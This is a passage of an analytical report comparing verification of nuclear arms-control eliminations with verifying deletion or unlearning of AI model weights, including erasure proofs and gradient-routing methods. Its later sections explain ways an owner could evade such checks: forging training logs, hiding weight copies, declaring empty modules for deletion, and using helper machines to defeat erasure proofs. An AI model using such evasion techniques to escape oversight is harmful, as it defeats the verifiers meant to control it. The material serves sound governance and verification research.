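| **Total** | **1,670** | **3,500** | **1,718** | **2,832** | |

Elsewhere Knox gives the American total as 1,770, which is 100 more than the sum of her figures for the three forces. On either total, the United States could roughly double its deployed warheads without building any new missiles or warheads. Her figures for Russia imply an increase of 65 per cent, close to the "up to 60 percent" given by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Some analysts think Russia could add far more, because its stocks and production are harder to see.

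Rearming times vary mostly for practical reasons. Bombs and cruise missiles can travel to an air base by road, and the Bulletin estimates that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days. Submarines have to take turns returning to port. The 400 American land-based missiles carry one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Air Force lacks the spare people and facilities to refit them quickly.

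Neither country is likely to load every warhead it can. The Federation notes that a submarine whose missiles all carried eight warheads would have fewer options for a limited strike. Adding warheads to missiles in fixed silos also makes each silo a more valuable target, and Knox says this is why the United States reduced its silo missiles to one warhead each.

The protection gained by destroying delivery vehicles therefore depended on what was left to carry the warheads. Once the INF Treaty banned their missiles, no other American weapon was designed to carry the W84, and the United States had to redesign the W85 as a bomb. Under START I and its successor, both countries kept missiles that carried fewer warheads than they could hold. Missiles in the 280 working tubes on American submarines could carry 2,240 warheads, more than the 1,920 that Knox thinks are available for them. The supply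 of warheads now limits that force more than the number of launchers the treaties allowed.

Most of the warheads of the 1980s are gone, although no treaty ever required a country to dismantle one. NTI puts the world's stockpile at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and roughly 12,000 today. Destroying the delivery vehicles probably helped, because a warhead with nothing to carry it still has to be guarded and maintained. But the end of the Cold War gave both governments other reasons to cut, and the two effects are hard to separate. Dismantlement is also unfinished. Knox lists 1,477 retired American warheads and 1,150 retired Russian ones that still exist.

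## What destroying, checking and rebuilding cost

Eliminating a weapon involves three costs. The owner pays to destroy it, and the other side pays to check that it is gone. A government that later decided to cheat would have to pay the restoration cost of bringing the weapon back into use. Negotiators want destruction and checking to be cheap and restoration to be expensive.

### How much destruction is enough

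Suppose a government wants one more launcher than a treaty allows. It can repair one that it has cut up, or build a new one. If *R* is the cost of restoring the old launcher and *N* is the cost of building a new one, the cheapest way to get the extra launcher costs:

min(*R*, *N*)

Suppose a new launcher costs $1 million (all figures here are invented). If a crew only unbolts the old one, restoring it might cost $20,000. A cheating country would start from the old parts, so the other side would have to keep track of all of them. Cutting through solid beams away from the joints might raise the restoration cost to $600,000. That is still cheaper than a new launcher, so the other side would still have to track the pieces.

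If further cuts raise the restoration cost to $1 million, the wreck no longer gives a cheat any advantage, and the other side can stop watching it. Cutting it up even more would cost the owner money without making cheating more expensive, because a cheat would build a new launcher instead. The other side would still have to watch for new production, but it had to do that anyway.

Any comparison of the two costs also has to account for the risk of getting caught, because a country that cheats can hide the repair of a truck in a shed much more easily than it can hide a working missile factory. For this reason, the 1974 procedures for silos also required that satellites be able to detect a restoration. The rule also doesn't help with weapons that the owner never declared, such as the SS-23s in Eastern Europe.

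START I's display periods fit this reasoning. Once a destroyed bomber had spent its 90 days in the open, the owner could sell the scrap and the other side had no further interest in it. Reversing an American B-52H conversion, by contrast, might cost about $150,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a new bomber, so Russia had good reason to want to check those aircraft for as long as they flew.

### What the owners paid

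*The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996) reports that the US Army and Air Force spent $128 million destroying their 846 INF missiles. The 403 Pershings accounted for 84 per cent of this, at about $267,000 each, compared with about $46,000 for each cruise missile. Much of the difference came from flying the Pershing stages home from West Germany. Sawing up a cruise missile is also simpler than burning a rocket motor.

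These sums were small compared with the cost of the weapons. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, put total programme costs up to fiscal year 1987 at $2.6 billion for the Pershing II and $3.45 billion for the ground-launched cruise missile. That is about $10.5 million for each Pershing II then due for destruction and $7.8 million for each cruise missile. Replacements would have cost less, because these totals include development. But even at a quarter of the cost, destroying a Pershing would have cost about a tenth as much as replacing it, and destroying a cruise missile about 2 per cent as much.

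The United States also saved money by no longer operating the missiles. According to Krass, GAO estimated these savings at $219 million in fiscal year 1988 and $240 million in 1989, so either year's savings would have covered the cost of destruction.

Destroying the B-52s cost even less. Preparing each bomber for the guillotine took about 300 hours, and the Los Angeles Times reported that its 100,000 pounds of scrap then sold for 20 cents a pound, or about $20,000. If the 300 hours were hours of labour, that is about 38 working days. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) allows $250 a day for military staff on treaty work, which would put the labour at a little over $9,000 per aircraft. The scrap would have covered this and left some money for the crane, and the Air Force also kept the engines and other reusable parts,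 so it may well have come close to breaking even.

The Soviet Union met its INF deadlines without outside help, although it had more than twice as many missiles to destroy as the United States. Its successors had much less money. Krass describes Belarus and Ukraine as struggling to eliminate the weapons left on their territory. The United States had a strong interest in seeing them gone and paid much of the cost through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which had destroyed nearly 500 silos by 2008.

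The United States therefore often paid for the destruction as well as the checking. This helped verification, because a government that hires the contractor learns a great deal about the work, as the Americans did with the last Tu-160 at Pryluky.

### What the inspectors cost

When the United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, officials expected it to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, according to Harahan. It had 241 staff in 1990 and 517 in 1991, but by then it was also preparing for START I and treaties on nuclear tests and conventional forces.

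The agency sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations. They saw 1,846 missiles destroyed. Lajoie put the total at about 6,000 accountable items, including the missiles, launchers, canisters and other equipment. That is an average of about 14 missiles, or 47 items of all kinds, per team.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an elimination inspection in the Soviet Union took 10 to 15 Americans and lasted 21 days. Their time cost $105,000 to $160,000 and their transport $45,000 to $80,000, for a total of $150,000 to $240,000 per team, or $10,500 to $17,000 per missile. Watching the destruction of a Soviet missile cost the United States less than a tenth of what it spent on destroying a Pershing, largely because Soviet crews worked in batches and a team cost about the same whether it watched one missile or 40.

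The inspected country also had to pay for escorts, transport within its borders, food and lodging. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted Soviet inspectors in the western United States, told Harahan's agency that about three-quarters of his work on an elimination was logistics. In the early days he borrowed vehicles and rooms from an air base and promised to pay for them later.

Krass notes that hosting an inspection generally costs more than carrying one out, because the host has to protect secrets that the treaty does not cover. In the extreme case, at the Magna rocket plant in Utah, the Congressional Budget Office cites reports that the United States spent roughly $100 million securing communications in the area so that the Soviet inspectors at the gate could not gather unrelated information. That is nearly as much as it spent destroying all 846 missiles.

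Most of the early forecasts of what monitoring would cost the United States turned out to be too high.

| Monitoring under the INF Treaty | Congressional Budget Office forecast | Later estimate cited by Krass |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections of Soviet sites | $1–2 million a year | $0.75 million a year |
| Factory gates at Magna and Votkinsk | $30–50 million a year | $12.4 million a year |
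| All monitoring over 13 years | $641–1,216 million | $490 million |

Part of the gap arises because the later estimates leave out the work of the FBI and the intelligence agencies. They also leave out most of the salaries of military inspectors, because the armed forces would have paid them anyway. Krass thinks that such hidden costs typically add a few per cent. That seems low if it includes salaries, since staff time makes up about two-thirds of the Congressional Budget Office's price for an elimination inspection. The forecasts were probably still too high, but by less than the table suggests.

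### Satellites or inspectors

In January 1988, as the Senate prepared to debate the INF Treaty, Halsted, a former director of public affairs at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called inspection "oversold" in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. He argued that satellites and other intelligence would provide the grounds for suspecting a site. If inspectors then found nothing there, Washington could conclude either that the Soviet Union was complying or that it had hidden the evidence. An inspection might therefore reduce American confidence in the treaty.

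Halsted put more trust in the lack of a motive to cheat. The Soviet Union could openly build more SS-25s, which could hit every target the SS-20 had covered, so it had no good reason to accept the expense and risk of hiding SS-20s.

Lajoie, who ran the inspections, agreed that satellites mattered more, calling them "by far the more crucial capability" because they covered the whole Soviet Union, while his teams could visit only the sites on the list. But he also said that his inspectors could establish "with great certitude" what was and was not happening at those sites. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, which Baker, Hart and Doherty wrote for the Pentagon before the treaty, had similarly treated inspectors as an addition to satellites, not an alternative, because inspectors can go only where the other side lets them.

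Halsted's objection is strongest for short-notice visits to look for hidden weapons and much weaker for eliminations, where the owner presents a particular missile and the inspectors measure it and watch it being destroyed. Satellites could not count the SS-20s in a crater, but they were enough to check that silos and submarine tubes had been destroyed.

The two are hard to compare on price. Unofficial estimates collected by the Congressional Budget Office suggest that one advanced American imaging satellite may have cost around $1.5 billion, about three times the $490 million estimate for monitoring the INF Treaty for 13 years. But the United States had bought its satellites to watch Soviet forces, and during the Cold War officials treated their use for arms control as free. Krass suggests that if treaties accounted for a tenth of the budgets of the main American satellite and signals intelligence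 agencies, the cost in the mid-1990s would have been about $1 billion a year.

A procedure that relies on satellites is therefore cheap mainly for a country that already has them. Its cost also depends on the kind of limit. Krass points out that because the INF Treaty completely banned the missiles it covered, satellites could photograph the old bases fairly infrequently, just to check that nothing had come back. A treaty that only caps the number of missiles needs more frequent observation.

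### Why New START asked for less

New START required much less destruction than START I for both silos and bombers. START I's procedure for mobile missiles shows which costs gave negotiators a reason to simplify.

One large expense was disposing of the solid fuel safely. Krass reports that, to prepare for START, the Defense Department planned to spend $62 million over three years learning how to destroy solid-fuel motors without harming the environment. That was nearly half of what it had cost to destroy all the INF missiles. START I did not end up requiring the United States to destroy any missiles.

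The other large expense was keeping inspectors at the site while crews destroyed the missiles. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other weapons, had already led to a cheaper method. The treaty allowed inspectors to watch an entire elimination, but the United States and other parties found it enough to come at the beginning and the end. Inspectors recorded the tanks' serial numbers, left, and later checked the numbers on the pieces.

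The same method could work for mobile missiles, which had carried unique identifiers since START I. Short-notice INF inspections cost $60,000 on average. If a short visit to examine the remains cost about the same, it would be less than half the price of a three-week stay. A disputed 2016 report of unbolted SS-25 parts suggests that American inspectors worked this way under New START. The method requires remains to examine, so it would not suit a missile that a crew had blown up.

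Lighter procedures were also more reasonable under a ceiling than under a ban. New START let both countries keep making missiles, so a government that wanted an extra one could try to divert it from a working production line. Cutting a retired missile into smaller pieces would not have made that any harder. By this reasoning, the last few cuts under START I cost money and added little protection, though the negotiators may also have had other reasons for the lighter procedures.

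### The 9M729

The INF Treaty is the best test of the idea that only new production still needs watching once weapons are destroyed. There is no sign that Russia ever rebuilt an SS-20 or any other missile that Soviet crews had destroyed. But in July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had broken the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

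The Congressional Research Service sets out the American account. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s and had finished testing it by 2015. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

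Russia denied the American claims about the 9M729 missile, and did not acknowledge that it existed until the United States had published its name. Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, called the claims "fabrications" and said the missile was an improved version of a permitted one. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range in September 2017.

In January 2019 Russia showed the canister of its 9M729 missile to journalists and foreign military attachés. It said the missile was slightly longer than an older, similar one because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not increase its range. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the Americans objected, correctly, that a canister could not show how far a missile flies. A single test on a date of Russia's choosing does not prove much either. The United States has not published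 its evidence in full, but it says it gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. The American account seems considerably more likely to be true.

If Coats is right, the INF eliminations worked as designed, and Russia got round them by building something new. The treaty allowed inspections for no more than 13 years, so they had ended by 2001, several years before Coats thinks the work began.

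The treaty had also left open a cheap route to a new missile. Because it did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, Russia could legally develop a long-range cruise missile, test it over its full distance, and then put it on a truck. The cost of restoring an SS-20 had no bearing on this. The rule therefore needs a third term for the cost of adapting something that the treaty permits, *A*:

min(*R*, *N*, *A*)

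However thoroughly an owner destroys its old weapons, a cheat will take the cheapest of the three routes.

The case also complicates Halsted's argument about motive. He was probably right that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat in 1988, but Russia's interests had evidently changed by the mid-2000s, and a treaty of unlimited duration has to work even when a party's interests change.

According to press reports, American intelligence had identified suspicious activity by 2008, and the Obama administration raised the matter with Russia repeatedly from 2013. The Congressional Budget Office had written in 1990, about earlier Soviet violations, that a country able to detect a violation may not be able to deter or prevent it. In Geneva in January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire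 banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and said it would accept only the destruction of the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure.

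## How deleting model weights differs from destroying a missile

If a government demanded the destruction of a dangerous machine-learning model, as the United States did with the 9M729 missile, the owner would have to delete the weights. This is the simplest kind of removal because no part of the model is meant to survive. But deletion lacks most of the properties that made the destruction of missiles convincing.

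### Totals, identity, visibility and restoration

The INF inspectors started from a declared total, and each missile could be in only one place. Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can copy it, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. A model with 35 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which a link of ten gigabits per second can copy in under a minute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a limit of the nuclear analogy, because copying weights involves nothing like the physical constraints on fissile material.

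Even an honest owner might struggle to count every copy of a model's weights, since it probably keeps backups and runs the model on many servers. A dishonest owner could leave a copy off the list, much as the Soviet declarations omitted the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, and would not need a base or a crew to maintain it.

In one respect a file is easier to identify than a missile. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice no two different files produce the same one. An owner could declare the hash without revealing the weights, and an inspector could later confirm that the file being deleted was the declared one. But if the owner changes a single weight very slightly, the hash changes completely while the model behaves almost identically. The inspector therefore cannot use the hash to rule out that the owner kept a near-copy.

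Weights also give off nothing that a detector could pick up. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Satellites can't confirm a deletion either, because the data centre looks the same afterwards and can carry on with permitted work.

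The greatest difference is how easily a deleted model can be restored. If a copy of the weights survives, restoring the model takes almost no effort. If no copy survives, the owner has to train the model again, but still has the training data, the code and staff who remember what worked. Like the warheads that both countries kept, these make it easier to rebuild what was destroyed. Retraining a large model would still take a lot of computation, although probably less each year as training methods improve.

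A treaty could also require the owner to delete its data and code, but both are as easy to copy as the weights, and the staff would still know how they trained the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at limiting the spread of such knowledge instead. If the leading groups did not publish or leak their methods, others could learn only what the open-source community knew, which might put them only several months behind the frontier.

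### Proofs of erasure

An owner can give good evidence that one particular machine no longer holds the weights. Watching a technician type a delete command proves little, because the command may leave the data on the disk. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed filling the memory with something else. They were thinking of small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might contain malicious software. Their basic method has three steps:

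1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends them back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Nobody can compress truly random data, so a device that returns every bit of it correctly must have used all its memory to store it, leaving no room for the old contents.

Suppose a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds the 70-gigabyte model. The verifier sends 80 gigabytes of random data, or 640 billion bits. If the chip keeps the model, it has room for only ten gigabytes of the random data and can return the other 560 billion bits correctly only by chance. The probability of that is one in 2^560,000,000,000. Even if it kept only 16 bytes of its old contents, the chance of passing would be one in 2^128, or about one in 3 × 10^38. At ten gigabits per second, the data takes 64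 seconds to travel each way.

The device can return a short code, computed from the random data with a key, instead of sending all the data back. The verifier uses the last few bits of the random data as the key, so the device cannot start computing the code until it has received everything else. Without a key, a cheating device could compute the code as the data arrived and store none of it. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, Perito and Tsudik estimated that the transfer would take about 59 seconds, and the fastest of the codes they tried took another 28 seconds to compute.

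Checking a random sample of blocks is quicker still, if the verifier chooses them after sending all the data. A chip that had kept the whole 70-gigabyte model would be missing seven-eighths of the random data, so it would pass a check of ten blocks about once in a billion attempts. If the chip had kept only 0.8 gigabytes of the model, or 1 per cent of its memory, the verifier would need to check about 500 blocks to have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing the fragment.

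The verifier has to know how much memory the machine has, because an undeclared drive could hold the model. The verifier also has to be sure that nobody has altered the hardware and that no other machine is helping. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can trivially defeat the earlier methods if another machine computes the answer for it. Their own protocols allow a helper if the connection to it is relatively slow. Machines in a data centre are built to exchange data quickly, so an inspector there would probably still have to unplug the cables.

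A proof of this kind cannot show that no copy exists on another machine. An owner could move the weights elsewhere the day before the test, pass it without cheating, and copy them back the day after. The method would be much more useful if monitors had confined the weights to one sealed group of machines since training, because wiping those machines would then destroy every copy.

### Why weights cannot show what a model learned from

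An owner may prefer to convert the model, keeping it but removing part of what it has learned. Privacy law prompted much of the research on this kind of removal, called unlearning. People in the European Union can ask a company to erase their data, and a model trained on the data may have memorised some of it. In exact unlearning, the company trains a new model from scratch without the data. This is expensive, so approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Researchers often judge these methods by how closely the result matches a retrained model.

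Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this closeness proves nothing, because training can produce the same weights with or without the data in question. Their argument depends on how training works. A computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

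new weights = old weights − *η* × average gradient over the batch

The gradient is the change to the weights computed from an example, and *η* sets the size of the step. The step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, so different batches can produce the same step. For example, three examples with gradients of 2, 4 and 9 for some weight average 5, and so do three with 1, 6 and 8. With many weights the match will not be exact, but the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so an auditor has to accept any step within a small tolerance.

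Suppose the auditor asks for a log of the whole training run, with the batch used at each step and the weights that resulted. In the log, the owner replaces every batch that contained the disputed data with a batch from the rest of its data that has nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The log now describes a run that never used the disputed data, and every step passes the auditor's check, even though the owner has not changed the final weights.

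Forging is easier with large batches, because their averages vary less. Let *σ*² be the variance of the update from a single example, added up over all the weights, and let *b* be the batch size. The chance that a batch's update is at least *ε* away from the overall mean is at most:

*σ*² / (*bε*²)

Two batches that are both within *ε* of the mean are within 2*ε* of each other, so one can stand in for the other if the auditor tolerates that difference. With *σ*² = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, the chance that a batch falls more than *ε* from the mean is at most 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 examples and 1 per cent for batches of 10,000. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source. To guarantee a forgery however small the tolerance, the owner must also be free to choose the batch size and keep collecting data.

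The researchers tried this on LeNet5, a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They removed one example, sampled the training steps that had used it, and searched random batches of the remaining data for the closest match. With batches of 1,000, the forged step was about 10⁻⁶ from the original, before any hardware noise. They left language models to later work and acknowledged that a better auditing scheme might catch their forgeries.

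This is strong evidence against trusting a log when the disputed data is one ordinary example among thousands. It is less clear that an owner could hide a whole subject this way. Texts on making a pathogen may be unlike anything else in the training data, so the remaining data may contain no batch with a similar effect. Forging can also take a lot of computation. If the owner tries 100 candidate batches for each forged step, forging takes more computation than honest retraining once the disputed data appears in more than one batch in 100. A company that only wanted to save money would then retrain, but a government that wanted to keep the capability might still forge the log.

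Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors can check only an owner's claim to have followed a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. They suggest verifiable computing, in which a computer produces proof that it ran a stated calculation on stated data. They think auditors would also need controls on where the data came from, because an owner could run a genuine calculation on forged batches. Like the INF inspectors at an SS-20 explosion, the auditors would have to rely on a record made beforehand.

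*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an auditor might get such a record. During training, each chip would occasionally save a signed snapshot of its part of the weights, and a data centre that both sides trusted would re-run parts of the training. The snapshots alone would not prevent forgery, because a forged log contains the same weights as the real one. The proposal therefore also tests whether the model, at various points in training, had memorised the examples it had supposedly just seen. The paper estimates that the snapshots on individual chips are one to five years away.

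*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that comparison with a retrained model is generally not auditable, but proposes that an auditor check the model's outputs instead of the procedure, using a statistical test of independence. The paper proves that a model that passes and stays useful enough meets the older definition of approximate unlearning. Checking outputs is probably better for arms control, since a rival cares more about what a model can do than about what it was trained on.

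### What comparisons with arms control have concluded

In his 2023 paper, Baker is cautiously optimistic, but only about rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He chose chips because algorithms and data are harder to track. He concludes that the foreseeable problems could be reduced to ones that nuclear treaties had managed. First, though, researchers would have to develop affordable ways of inspecting chips without exposing their users' secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could later expand.

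Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but weaker earlier ones did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier safeguards concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Hidden model weights would be harder to find than such facilities, because they need neither a special building nor uranium.

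*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check how states use AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so its methods might catch an owner who retrains a large deleted model but not an owner who keeps a copy on a disk.

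*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Hickey (2024) drew a lesson from the INF Treaty about making permitted and restricted AI systems technically distinguishable. Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by its dimensions, but two AI models of the same design may differ only in the values of their weights, so measuring their size would not tell them apart.

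*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic about looking inside models. Treaty verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and the paper finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's internal parts do, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is compatible with Baker's optimism, because inspectors can count chips without understanding the models that run on them.

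Several proposals therefore focus on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites START I's inspections as a precedent, would have states gather their AI chips in monitored facilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that anyone using AI to automate banned research would probably need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. If so, controlling the chips would limit what an owner could do with a hidden copy of the weights. Chip controls could make it hard to retrain the 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example or run it on a large scale, but they would have to be extremely tight to stop someone from running one copy, because it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

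## Training a model so that a capability can be cut out

An owner who wants to remove one dangerous capability from a model and keep the rest can use ordinary unlearning on the trained weights. An inspector then has little to check, because nobody knows which weights held the knowledge.

Some researchers instead choose in advance where in the model the dangerous knowledge will go. The owner can then remove it by deleting a declared set of weights. Anyone who has the model files from before and after the deletion can confirm that those weights are gone and the rest are unchanged, which is about as simple as measuring a shortened truck chassis. But comparing the files cannot show that the deleted weights ever held the knowledge. An owner could declare and delete an empty part, much as a government might have offered inspectors a dummy missile. The most important result in each experiment is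 therefore how much of the knowledge remained in the model after the deletion.

### A separate model for each shard

An early version of the idea came from research on privacy. Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), proposed a method called SISA, or sharded training, which works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate groups, called shards, and each shard into slices.
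2. It trains one model on each shard, adding a slice at a time and saving the weights before each addition. The models exchange no information.
3. To answer a question, it runs every model and combines the answers.
4. To remove an example, it goes back to the weights that it saved before adding that example's slice, and retrains that one model from there.

The other models were not trained on the example, so they don't have to change. With ten equal shards, removing one example takes at most about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain everything.

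Sharding saves much less retraining if the unwanted examples are scattered. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that retraining takes a lot of computation when deletion requests affect several shards at once. If 20 unwanted documents fall at random among ten shards, they will affect nearly nine of them on average. A developer that knows what it may have to remove can put all of it in one shard, then drop the model trained on that shard.

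The harder problem is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as "an ensemble of weak learners". According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), the method keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs other techniques to do so on complex ones. Language is a complex task, and a model trained only on virology papers would have to learn grammar from them too. Later methods mostly avoid this problem by adding a small removable part to one shared model of general knowledge.

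### Blocking part of each update

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of those changes, depending on what the example is about. In simplified form, the update for each weight becomes:

new weight = old weight − *η* × *m* × gradient

As before, *η* is the step size. The new term, *m*, is the mask, which is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 otherwise.

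Suppose a model has just two weights. Weight A starts at 0.50 and belongs to the part the developer will keep. Weight B starts at 0.20 and belongs to the removable part. The step size is 0.1. A virology text produces a gradient of 2 for A and 3 for B. Ordinary training would move A to 0.30 and B to −0.10. The developer instead multiplies each gradient by a mask, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, so A stays at 0.50 and only B moves. For a cookery text, the developer reverses the masks. The text produces a gradient of 1 for A, so A moves to 0.40. When training ends, the developer sets B to zero and keeps A.

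Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to the signals that pass backwards between layers during training, and it can take values other than 0 and 1. The mask doesn't change the calculation that produces the model's answer, so that calculation uses the whole network even when training can update only one region.

The researchers removed knowledge in three steps. First, they added new neurons (small units of calculation) to some of the model's layers. Then they trained the model from scratch, reducing or reversing learning in those layers' original neurons on selected words in the unwanted texts. Finally, they deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

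Their first test used a model with 28 million weights and a set of simple children's stories. The unwanted stories were the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When the researchers labelled only some of these, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than data filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering best resisted an attempt to train the knowledge back in. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the method was applied to more text.

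The second test was closer to a real danger. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They measured the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. Deleting the neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages.

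After the repair training, and a little retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the model typically gave the right word about 17 per cent less probability in virology and 3 per cent less elsewhere. These results, which the researchers call striking, show that the effect was concentrated in virology, but a 17 per cent reduction would not reassure a rival government. The repair also weakens the inspector's check, because it changes the weights that were supposed to stay the same.

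More promisingly, the removable part also picked up related knowledge that the researchers had not routed there. In a model with 303 million weights, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal signal. After training, the words most closely associated with that position also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento.

Once the removable part has learned something useful from labelled texts, the model also uses that part to predict similar unlabelled texts. This reduces its errors on those texts, so the other weights have less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If it holds in general, a developer does not need to find every dangerous document.

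### Masking in both directions

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and measured how much knowledge ends up outside the part of the model meant to hold it. Its version, selective gradient masking, sets aside a few neurons and one attention head (a unit that relates words in a text to one another) in each layer. It then treats three kinds of text differently.

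| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Removable part only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the removable part | The rest only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

At the end, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

The rule for harmless text trains the rest of the model to work without the removable part, so the cut should do less damage. If every text were labelled correctly, the retained weights would also learn only from harmless text, in calculations that left out the removable part, so the unwanted text could hardly affect them. But the researchers left most of the harmless text unlabelled, which lets the two parts influence each other.

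In their first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They measured leakage by working out how much Spanish text an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as their model did after the cut. In one run they left 144 million tokens (words or parts of words) unlabelled, a fifth of the Spanish text. After the cut, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. With data filtering the leakage would be 100 per cent by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any unwanted text that the filter misses.

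Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. But the models had only eight million to 64 million weights, and Spanish is easier to separate from English than weapons biology is from medicine.

The second experiment dealt with overlapping subjects. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared it with two models trained on filtered text. The weak filter left out articles classified as biology, while the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows what share of an ordinary training run would have matched each model's performance in each subject.

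| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models score above 100 per cent in the last column because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than even the strict filter and kept considerably more of the neighbouring sciences. The masked model still lost the equivalent of over a third of its training in those sciences, which is a serious drawback if it is meant for doctors or chemists. A repeat of the experiment that removed articles on the military and warfare gave similar results.

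Before the cut, the full model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15 per cent of the way through its training, because biology articles could change only 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of 32 attention heads. Approved users would have had little reason to want it. When the researchers enlarged the removable part and let biology articles change some of the shared weights too, the full model rose to 70 per cent, but the model left after the cut also rose, from 1 to 12 per cent. At least with these settings, a developer has to choose between a clean cut and a useful full model.

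### Memorised passages

An owner might want to remove a particular text from a model, such as a copyrighted article or someone's medical record. Models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) sets aside a group of neurons to hold these passages. Each passage activates its own fixed subset of these neurons whenever it appears, so the memory of it builds up there. Deleting the group is meant to remove the memorised wording and leave general language ability in the other neurons.

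This worked at a range of model sizes in tests on children's stories. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss near zero, while the loss stayed high in models that used the sinks. The method depends on recognising repeats, so it isolated the memorised text less well when the researchers gave half the repetitions inconsistent labels. It also broke down when each passage activated too large a share of the neurons.

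This seems of limited use for arms control. A dangerous capability usually comes from many documents that say related things in different words, and a model can have the capability without being able to recite any of the documents.

### Modules that can be switched off

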